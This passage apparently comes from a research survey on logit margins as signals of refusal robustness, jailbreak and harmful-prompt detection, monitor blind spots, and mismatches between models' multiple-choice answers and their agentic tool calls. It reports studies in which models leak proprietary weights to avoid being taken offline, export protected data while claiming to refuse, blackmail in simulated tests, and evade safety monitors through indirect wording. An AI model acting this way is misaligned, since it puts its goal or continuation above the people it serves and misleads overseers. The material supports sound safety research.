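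Other training methods affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several attacks less successful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as DPO between tokens 20 and 100. A first-token gap can't distinguish a model trained this way from one whose safety training affects only the first few tokens. Telling them apart would require measuring the margin again after supplying harmful openings of several lengths.

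The words of a reply may also be a poor source of signal this far in. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then read the model's internal state at that marker. That state separated harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than the state at the last written token did. The method requires access to the model's internals, so someone with only output scores can't use it.

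### Refusals at higher temperatures

Temperature divides the gap, so with a gap of 3.0, the best refusal token is 20 times as probable as the best compliant one at temperature 1 but only 4.5 times as probable at temperature 2. With a gap of 12.7, the ratio falls from 330,000 to about 570, which still makes a compliant opening rare. Raising the temperature should therefore turn refusals with small gaps into failures long before it affects those with large gaps.

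Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the prompts that each of seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across combinations of model and prompt set. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

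In Larsen's tests, by contrast, models complied least at the highest temperature, possibly because their text became incoherent. Howard and colleagues used filters that discard low-ranked tokens, which keeps text readable at high temperatures, and they did not count incoherent replies as non-refusals.

Their figures also suggest that fragile refusals are concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of being lost on each draw, 57% of prompts would lose at least one refusal in ten draws, well above the observed range. Incoherent replies explain part of the difference, because they count as lost refusals but not as coherent non-refusals. The rest is what we would expect if some prompts are much closer to the boundary than others. Howard and colleagues didn't test whether the first-token gap identifies those prompts, which would be a useful and inexpensive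 experiment.

Losing a refusal can be harmless. About half of the prompts in the study were ones a model should answer, and some of the original refusals were mistakes. A model can also change the wording of a refusal and still refuse. Qwen2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples differed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those were still refusals.

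Because refusals have uniform openings, a service can protect them with little delay. Howard and colleagues had the model generate the first few tokens greedily. If these match a known refusal opening, the model finishes the refusal greedily. Otherwise, the service discards them and samples the reply at the usual high temperature. This preserved 98.3% of refusals and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other requests. The method does not protect against harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

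### Following the margin through a reply

A jailbroken model can start to comply and then refuse, or mention its rules and then comply. A first-token measurement can't distinguish these cases. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the margin at every token, a method they call Temporal Logit Observability.

The method uses two English word lists. The refusal list has 26 entries, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal", and the compliance list has 21, such as "Sure", "Certainly" and "Step 1". At each step t,

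S(t) = average of the ten highest compliance-list logits − average of the ten highest refusal-list logits

A positive value indicates a lean towards compliance, which is the reverse of Li and Liu's sign convention. The method splits phrases into tokens and ignores their order, so the "1" from "Step 1" counts as evidence of compliance wherever it appears.

Park and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters against three kinds of jailbreak: a multi-turn conversation, an optimised string of text, and a template. Each of the 12 combinations had 60 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones in the same jailbreak format. The raw margin was hard to interpret because its average before the first token leaned towards compliance in all 12 combinations, including two in which only 5% of the attacks succeeded.

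They therefore placed each average on a scale between two reference points:

relative position = (successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (harmless requests − all harmful requests)

A relative position of 0 means that successful attacks look like the average harmful request, and 1 means that they look like harmless requests in the same format. For the template attack on Llama, the average margin before the first token was 4.43 for harmful requests and 6.50 for harmless ones. Successful attacks had a relative position of 0.35, about a third of the way from the harmful average to the harmless one.

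Attacks with similar success rates could have quite different relative positions. The template attack succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama and 58.3% on Qwen, but its relative position, averaged over the whole reply, was 0.84 on Llama and 0.31 on Qwen. The scale becomes less informative when most attacks succeed, because the average for all harmful requests then consists mainly of successes. At a success rate of 80%, the scale shows only a fifth of the difference between successful and failed attacks.

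The crossing time, which is the number of tokens before the margin first leaned towards refusal, predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.784 over all 720 harmful requests. A check for refusal keywords scored 0.748, and the two confidence intervals overlap. When scores were calculated separately for each of the 12 combinations of model and attack and then averaged, the keyword check scored 0.702 and the crossing time 0.679, so some of the crossing time's overall advantage comes from distinguishing easy combinations from hard ones. For the optimised text attack on Qwen, the crossing time was close to chance, at 0.519.

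Park and colleagues also used the margin to stop replies early. If the margin hadn't leaned towards refusal within five tokens, they replaced the rest of the reply with a standard refusal. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, entirely because fewer template and optimised text attacks succeeded. The rule stopped no additional multi-turn attacks on any of the four models, including Qwen, where 40% of those attacks succeeded.

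The rule stopped none of the plain harmless requests, but 46% of the harmless requests in a jailbreak format. Also requiring a warning sign before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. The zero for plain requests is surprising, since a harmless question shouldn't make a model lean towards refusal. The word lists may be responsible. In three of the four models, harmless requests in the optimised text format also had an average margin on the refusal side, so a lean towards refusal on this measure doesn't always mean the model is close to refusing.

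### Refusal tokens as an alarm

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, used the first-token scores to detect harmful prompts even when the model answers them. They started from the observation that refusal tokens tend to score higher after a harmful prompt than after a harmless one, even if a compliant token still scores highest. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) similarly reports that in diffusion language models, refusal tokens often appeared as candidates while the model was writing replies that ended up unsafe.

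The most direct approach is to sample many replies and count the refusals. With 100 replies to each of 200 test prompts, this caught none of the harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. Some harmless prompts seem to have drawn a refusal every time, so no threshold could separate them from the harmful ones. The logit of a single token did better, catching 9% of the harmful prompts with "Sorry" and 31% with "I". The final detector takes the log-odds of every token in the vocabulary and learns a weight for each from labelled prompts, with a penalty that pushes most weights close to zero.

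On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, a detector based on Llama 2 7B caught 81.2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate and 42.5% at 0.1%. Llama Guard, a separate model trained for this task, caught 49.7% and 5.3%. Changing the data reduced the detector's performance:

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Harmful prompts caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 42.5% |
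| LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat | 33.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 66.9% |
| ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 31.3% |

Both datasets contain real users' messages to language models, so the distribution shift between them is fairly mild. Compressing the model reduced detection more, lowering the share caught on ToxicChat from 43.9% to 18.2% in a separate comparison.

The detector worked better on models that were harder to jailbreak, which fits the idea that it picks up a suppressed refusal, but that can't be the whole explanation. A detector based on GPT-2, which has no safety training and so no trained refusals to suppress, still caught 40.9% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. GPT-2's first-token scores must therefore carry information about the topic or style of the prompt.

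Later detectors use other parts of the output. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) started with the probability of the model's most likely first token, expecting it to be lower for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. For one automated attack, the AUROC was 0.89 on Llama 2 13B but 0.05 on Vicuna 13B. On Vicuna, this probability was usually higher for jailbreaks, so a developer who copied the rule from Llama would mostly have flagged harmless requests.

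Adding a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" and raising the temperature used to calculate the score improved the method. Changing the temperature keeps each prompt's tokens in the same order, but it can change which prompt has the higher top probability. For example, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, while 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At temperature 2, the values are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first prompt ranks higher. With both changes, the AUROC for the same attack was between 0.75 and 0.96 on all six models.

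*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a classifier on the 50 highest logits at each of the first five tokens. *SelfGrader* (2026) prompts a guard model to rate the request with a number and reads the logits of the number tokens. Using number tokens avoids having to list every way to refuse, but the score depends on the guard model's assessment of the request and doesn't measure how close the chat model came to complying.

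### How many alarms are real

Catching 90% of harmful requests with 1% false alarms sounds good, but whether it is depends on how rare harmful requests are. If a share h of requests is harmful, and the detector catches a share d of those and falsely flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 1 in 110, are real. The table applies the same calculation to the ToxicChat results from Hu and colleagues.

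| Detector | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1% false alarms | 81 | 9,999 | 1 in 124 |
| Hu and colleagues, 0.1% false alarms | 43 | 1,000 | 1 in 25 |

Reducing false alarms tenfold makes each alarm about five times as likely to be real, but the detector then misses more than half of the harmful requests. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. Hu and colleagues report that their detector caught 24% of harmful requests at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, but the test set had only 4,721 harmless prompts, and 0.01% of them is less than half a prompt. The result therefore means no false alarms in 4,721 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%.

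An alarm that is wrong 111 times out of 112 can still justify a closer look at a request, though not blocking the user. The flagged requests are about 90 times as likely to be harmful as the average request, and a slower check has to examine only 1% of the traffic. If that second check also caught 90% of harmful requests and falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the first's, 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms would be real.

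### Indirect wording and other languages

The independence assumption is doubtful, and so is the way these tests count successes. Hu and colleagues label each prompt as harmful or harmless, so their detector's successes include requests the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) looks separately at the requests a model answers.

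Karne took 647 harmful requests, each in indirect, direct and blunt wordings with the same aim, and sampled eight replies to each wording from Gemma 4 31B. The model complied at least once with 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct and 340 of the indirect. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests all eight times but answered a softer version. For 297 of these requests, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request.

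Eight refusals out of eight are therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to the same request in gentler words. A margin measured on the original wording can miss a failure that appears only with the gentler wording. Karne didn't measure token margins, so the experiment can't show whether the blunt versions of those 344 requests had smaller margins than the others.

The monitors failed on the same requests. Karne tested four classifiers on the prompt and three detectors on Gemma's internal state, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. When requests were worded indirectly, the monitors caught refused ones 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The best monitor caught 55% of the answered requests and the worst caught 4%. If all 100 harmful requests in the earlier example of a million were indirectly worded and answered, about 1 alarm in 180 would be real with the best monitor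 and 1 in 2,500 with the worst.

None of these monitors uses refusal tokens, but an alarm that does would probably have the same weakness. Gemma's internal signals associated with harmfulness and refusal both weakened as the wording softened. A refusal-token alarm depends on the model's tendency to refuse, so it should work worst where that tendency is weakest. Combining monitors helped little. In 15 of 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When an alarm from either monitor counted, no pair beat the best single monitor at the same false alarm rate.

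Training on varied wordings helped much more. When Karne trained one of the classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings, the share of answered indirect requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%. But it also flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts containing violent-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4%.

Karne's requests and the word lists used by Park and colleagues were all in English. A refusal in another language may contain no token on an English list, so the margin has to be rebuilt and checked for each language. Safety training may also transfer unevenly between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that in languages with little training data, models still represent harmful requests as harmful but fail to refuse them. If so, a detector based on the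 model's internal state could work in those languages even where one based on refusal tokens fails.

### Who can read the scores

A company that runs its own model can record every logit, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. Users of a commercial service get at most the top 20 tokens per step, as Memoli Buffa and Del Corro noted.

Twenty log-probabilities are too few for most of the methods in this section. Park and colleagues couldn't calculate their margin from them, because it needs either all of the logits or the values for the words on their lists. Li and Liu ranked candidate tokens using only the top 20, and their first choice matched the one from the full scores on at most 18% of prompts.

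A list of the 20 most probable tokens can still reveal the closest cases. If "Sure" appears in it with a probability of 3%, the user has found a near miss at the first token. If no compliant opening appears and the 20th token has a probability of one in 10,000, each missing opening has at most that probability. The user can't tell whether an opening's probability is one in 20,000 or one in a billion, and many unlisted openings could together exceed one in 10,000.

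When a model reasons before it replies, a wide gap at the first token of the final reply would be weak evidence that the refusal is secure, just as a wide margin on a final answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. An outside tester would also need the scores for the reasoning.

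## From a forced choice to an agent's action

An agent's actions can do harm even when its text is harmless. If it has a tool for sending files, one call can leak a confidential document before anyone reads its reply. Testing agents is slow, and a faster option is to present the decision as a question with two lettered answers and compare the letters' logits. This works only if the margin between the logits predicts whether the agent would make the tool call.

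Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that a model's answers to a questionnaire show how safely it would act as an agent, though they accept that the question is still open. They argue that an agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in what it reads, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes information. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether choices carry over to actions by giving one model the same dilemmas in eight forms, from a question with a one-letter answer to a simulated mailbox.

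### A goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In every conflict, the harmful action is the only way to preserve the goal. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms range from leaking an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba.

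In the shortest form, the prompt gives the goal and the harmful action, followed by two options. One option performs the action and preserves the goal, while the other refuses and loses it. The model answers with a single letter. The logit margin is

d = z(letter for the harmful action) − z(letter for refusal)

so a positive margin favours harm. Counting only the two letters, the probability of the harmful answer at temperature 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Models often favour a particular letter or position whatever the options say, so Jaipersaud and Creager averaged the margin over five wordings and both orders of the options.

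The margins varied fairly regularly with the stakes. In separate prompts, the model compared the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. A simple formula, in which importance raises the margin and severity lowers it, explained 56% of the variation in margins on conflicts that weren't used to fit it.

### Inserting each answer in turn

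Jaipersaud and Creager added a second stage to connect the letter to an action. After the model answers with a letter, it receives a new instruction to call exactly one of two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines it. The model may follow its earlier answer or reconsider.

If the model picks the harmful letter only once in 1,000 times, it takes thousands of runs to see what usually follows. The researchers therefore chose the letter themselves. They made two copies of each transcript that were identical except for the inserted letter, which was the harmful one in the first copy and the refusing one in the second. The model reads the same text whether it wrote the letter or somebody inserted it, so the insertion doesn't distort what comes next.

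Each inserted letter got 2,520 responses. The model made the harmful tool call 2,483 times after the harmful letter (98.5%) and 71 times after the refusing letter (2.8%). A regression that adjusts for wording and order gives 98.1% and 3.4%. If w is the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, the overall chance of a harmful call is therefore about

P = (1 − w) × 0.034 + w × 0.981

The researchers sampled the letters at temperature 0.7, so w = 1/(1 + exp(−d/0.7)). A margin of d = +1 gives w = 0.81 and a harmful call about 80% of the time. Letting the two constants vary between conflicts barely improved the predictions.

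However, the formula's predicted rate of harmful calls levels off at about 3.4%. The rate is about the same at a margin of −5, where w is less than one in 1,000, as at −10, where w is less than one in a million. Nearly all of these harmful calls come from the model acting against the answer in its transcript. So for conflicts where the model almost always chooses to refuse, a wider margin gives almost no further reassurance about how it will act.

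The 98% is also weaker evidence about agents than it seems. The model could see the letter when it acted, and it had only two tools. In 197 of the 252 conflicts, the rate of harmful calls was close to 0 or 1, which makes prediction easier. The experiment shows that a written answer strongly influences the next action, much as written reasoning determines a model's final answer. Agents don't normally write a letter before acting, so comparing letters and actions from separate runs is more relevant.

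### The same choice inside a story

Jaipersaud and Creager next turned 94 of the conflicts, covering all 18 harms, into short fictional scenarios and asked for a letter again. In one scenario, an accreditation panel will take the model offline for ten minutes unless the panel receives new evidence by 16:30. A file of proprietary model weights would satisfy the panel, but no outsider may receive it.

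The line that best fits the two sets of margins is

margin with story = −7.53 + 1.10 × original margin

An original margin of +5 becomes about −2, so the probability of the harmful letter falls from 99% to about 12%. The table shows the line's results for other margins.

| Original margin | Harmful letter, original question | Fitted margin with story | Harmful letter, with story |
|---|---|---|---|
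| 0 | 50% | −7.5 | 0.05% |
| +5 | 99.3% | −2.0 | 12% |
| +7 | 99.9% | +0.2 | 54% |
| +10 | 99.995% | +3.5 | 97% |

The last three rows have almost the same original probabilities, but the story separates them widely, which is a good reason to record margins as well as probabilities.

The order of the conflicts carried over to the new setting better than the level of the margins did. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.69, which means that about three in four pairs of conflicts keep their order if the margins follow a bell curve. The short question is therefore a reasonable way to choose which conflicts to test first. But it would give a developer a badly wrong estimate of how often the model picks harm in the new setting, and anyone who forecasts an agent's behaviour from multiple-choice questions faces the same problem.

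### Letters, sentences and tool calls

Jaipersaud and Creager then used the same 94 stories but changed the form of the answer. When the model answered with a letter, the harmful option had an average probability of 37.5%. The model chose the harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a tool call. Requiring a tool call thus moved the model back towards harm, after adding a story had moved it towards refusal.

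Individual conflicts could change much more. In the accreditation story, the harmful letter had a probability below 0.001 in all ten versions of the question, a margin below about −6.9. Anyone reading only the letters would have classed this conflict as a secure refusal, but the model sent the weights to the panel in all ten written answers and all ten tool calls.

Part of the difference may come from how the prompts describe the action. The lettered option describes it as a transfer of proprietary weights to an unauthorized party. In its own sentence, the model wrote that it would send the "Orion checkpoint bundle" to the panel, without mentioning the harm. The tool prompt also listed the file and the address needed to send it. The answer format changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

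Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had already found similar mismatches in ordinary multiple-choice tests. In *My Answer is C*, they gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model wrote. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many mismatches were refusals. The smaller model refused every question in one set of moral scenarios, but its first-token probabilities still produced an "answer" to each one.

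Asking the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Adding a sample answer to the prompt sometimes made it worse. When the sample was "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 gave C the highest letter score about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared models' written answers to multiple-choice questions with the option letters the models rated most likely. When the two often disagreed, the written answers were more stable under typos and reordered options. On MMLU exam questions, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 30.2% by its letters and 50.8% by its written answers. For a Mistral model whose letters and written answers disagreed only 10.2% of the time, the two methods were about equally accurate and stable.

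A first token can mislead even when it is one of the permitted letters. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. The remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model, so that the next token has to be the answer.

A margin between two letters also leaves out every other token. If "A" has a probability of 0.0002 and "B" has 0.0001, A is twice as likely as B, but the model will almost certainly write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only five numbers as answers. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most likely next token for a small Qwen3 model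 was a letter answering the quoted question. The median combined probability of the five numbers was about one in 700 trillion.

Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts calculated from the permitted numbers were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted options, which can be done without an answer key. A low total is a warning, though some scores in their tests ranked answers well even when the total was low.

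This problem doesn't explain the accreditation case, where the letter for refusing was the model's top token in all ten versions. The model would have answered with a refusal, but it acted differently when asked in another form.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

The same split between words and actions appears in models that refuse a request in ordinary chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Qwen3 14B, which refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, had the highest rate.

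The versions with tools were worded differently and named specific tools, so the wording may account for some of the gap. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in two models given identical prompts with and without tools. Both models refused the prompts when they had no tools.

A model can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out through tool calls in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but it had also called tools to retrieve and export the protected data. The paper found 219 such cases across all six models even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized.

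In such a run, a refusal margin measured at the start of the final reply comes too late, even if it is wide, because the model has already made the harmful call. A useful margin would compare making the call with not making it, at the point where the model decides. Gupta and colleagues measured something close to this inside the model. They found a direction in each model's activations associated with refusal, and measured activation along it just before the model responded to a request with tools available. Weaker activation predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

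Training a model to refuse in text sometimes also reduces its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes small tests in which models trained on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals made fewer harmful retrieval calls. But the training also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's calling rate on harmless requests to 80.7%.

### Runs that end without a decision

Jaipersaud and Creager's last three tests are closest to an agent's work. The model receives a goal, a mailbox of eight messages, and tools for reading mail and taking action. Each of the 94 conflicts has its own mailbox, and the model went through each one 20 times per test, for a total of 1,880 runs. In the easiest test, all the messages are open and a note names the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. The next test removes the note, so the model must work out the action from the messages. In the hardest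 test, the messages are closed and the model must find and read them first.

The share of runs that ended in harm fell from 0.453 to 0.254 and then to 0.028. The last figure looks like the result of a safe model. To check, Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two parts:

harm rate = share of runs that reach a resolution × share of those that are harmful

A run is resolved if it ends in the harmful action or in a refusal that accepts the loss of the goal. All other endings count as unresolved, including stopping early, asking someone else to decide, and taking a safe alternative. The last column of the table follows the accreditation conflict.

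| Form of the conflict | Resolved | Harmful, if resolved | Harmful overall | Accreditation conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, written answer | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Story, one tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Mailbox, action named | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% | 10 of 20 |
| Mailbox, messages open | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 7 of 20 |
| Mailbox, messages closed | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 1 of 20 |

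With the messages closed, 84% of runs reached no resolution, and only about 13% were refusals. In one run of the accreditation conflict, the model listed its inbox, opened a single message about an internal contact, and closed the task with the status "no action needed", so it never read that it was about to go offline. Runs could use up to 16 tool calls, and only 15 of the 1,880 reached that limit, so the model usually stopped on its own.

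The model caused harm about nine times as often when the messages were already open, so the 2.8% figure doesn't mean that it nearly always refuses. If an agent became more thorough and read all its mail, it could become much more dangerous without any change in how it weighs goals against harms.

The second factor, the harmful share of resolved runs, also fell, from 43.4% to 17.6%, when the model had to find the messages. This drop is harder to interpret because 25 of the 94 conflicts had no resolved runs and so contributed nothing to the 17.6%. When Jaipersaud and Creager allowed for the choice of goals and harms, the fall in resolution was still clear, but the fall in the harmful share was not.

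A language model classified how each run ended. One of the researchers labelled 30 runs without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 25. They matched on all ten runs with closed messages, which supports the finding about unresolved runs, but on only six of the ten runs with open messages and no note. The 25.4% rate is therefore less certain than the other two.

Gupta and colleagues found the same problem with low harm rates in another model. Command R 7B made unsafe calls on 11% of harmful requests with tools, the lowest rate of the five models. But it called a tool on only 11% of those requests, and every call was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so its low harm rate partly reflects how seldom it uses tools.

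### Other models and real settings

All of Jaipersaud and Creager's results come from one model, and the link between answers and actions may differ in others. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked several models which of a few options was right in a scenario, then separately put them in the role of the person choosing. OLMo-3 7B took an option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap, but Tulu 3, which starts from the same Llama weights and has different post-training, did not. Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller relative of the model in the goal–harm study, also showed no gap. A developer therefore can't assume that 98% agreement in one model will carry over to another, even one with the same pre-training.

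Some preferences that a model expresses in forced choices have no visible effect on its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A ranking fitted to those choices predicted other choices with 94% accuracy. The models then did writing tasks after being told that the best entry would fund an outcome they had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the same as chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect extra effort.

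*Value Leakage* (2026) measured effort by how long agents kept trying to send money with a tool that always failed. They tended to keep trying longer for recipients they had rated more highly. Preferences may therefore affect an agent's persistence even if they don't affect the quality of its writing.

The goal–harm scenarios are also invented, and the prompts for the tool choices and the mailboxes state this. The mailbox prompt describes the organization as fictional and disconnected, and all its people, messages and consequences as synthetic. The mailbox imitates the tests in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, where the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. Qwen's rates of harm might therefore have been higher if it had believed the consequences were real.

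## Following the continuations a model did not choose

The margins described so far compare options at a single step, but a harmful reply takes many tokens. A runner-up token shows little about harm until we know what the model would have written after it. Several groups have therefore generated replies a model could have given, to see what they say and how probable they are.

### One answer in many wordings

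Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that the probability of one wording can be a poor guide to the probability of its meaning. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability even if it gives the right meaning a high one, because most of that probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

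To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic cue such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. The corrected score measures how much the question raises a wording's probability, which is useful for picking from a list. Estimating how often the model will give an answer instead requires adding up the probabilities of all its wordings.

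Any list of wordings will miss some, but the missing ones don't always matter. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), unlisted wordings can't change which option wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two listed options. The same test works for refusals. Suppose the listed refusal openings have a total probability of 0.60, the listed compliant ones 0.25 and everything else 0.15. Refusing must be the more probable behaviour, because 0.15 is less than the gap of 0.35. If the totals were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the unlisted openings could reverse the order, because 0.20 is more than the gap of 0.10.

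A more complete approach scores whole replies. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) multiplies the token probabilities in each reply, groups the replies by meaning, and adds a category for replies that fit none of the groups.

### Harmful openings that turn into refusals

A reply that opens harmfully may still end in a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a test in which researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer to each of 384 requests and let Qwen3 8B continue. The original model gave a harmful answer in 47.4% of cases, so it avoided one about half the time. If the model in the three-token example also avoided a harmful answer half the time, its 3.3% chance of opening with "Sure" would mean about a 1.7% chance of a harmful reply through that opening.

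How often a model recovers depends on its training and on the system around it. In the same test, models given further training with existing methods for preserving safety gave harmful answers in 69% to 73% of cases. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that inserting the marker for the assistant's turn partway through a reply led to refusal rates above 95%, even when the supplied harmful text was long.

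These tests may misestimate how often a model recovers in ordinary sampling, because the researchers' openings can differ from the ones the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's simulated blackmail test and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into reasoning that was heading towards blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the outcome, and the models often ignored them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Starting from harmful openings sampled from the model would therefore give a better estimate of recovery.

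### Tokens that change the whole answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, define a forking token as one whose replacement by another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They looked for forking tokens in GPT-3.5's answers as follows:

1. Generate one answer and record up to ten likely tokens at each position, each with a probability of at least 5%.
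2. Put each of these tokens at its position in turn and let the model finish the answer 30 times.
3. Have a second model extract the final answers, then weight them by probability to get a distribution of answers for each position.

For one question about an actress, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34. The model wrote "Mia" there, and almost every continuation after that ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a physics question, the outcome depended on a single digit. The model wrote "9", which had a probability of 54%, while the right answer began with "8", which had 29%.

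Other forks look trivial. In one maths problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket and $504 if it didn't. Both were wrong, although the right answer had been the most likely at the start. The table gives the results for 30 questions per task.

| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
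| Maths, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths, open answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions needing several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories | 7% | 0.27 |

A sudden change is an abrupt shift in the distribution of answers at some point in the text the model wrote. Survival is the probability of reaching the end of that text without sampling an alternative token that would have greatly changed the distribution. Both measures are useful in the coin-flip task because the distribution never shifted suddenly along the written answers, but alternative tokens would often have changed it. Survival is low partly because small risks at each token add up over a whole answer, as they did with rounding errors.

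Later work has found similar forks in models newer than GPT-3.5. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three maths problems in which Llama 3.2 3B's greedy choice led to a wrong answer and its second- or third-ranked token led to the right one. In one, the model followed "There are 4 friends" with a comma and then left the birthday host out of its count. When it continued with the lower-ranked "invited" instead, it included the host. These problems were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often a lower-ranked token would correct a wrong answer.

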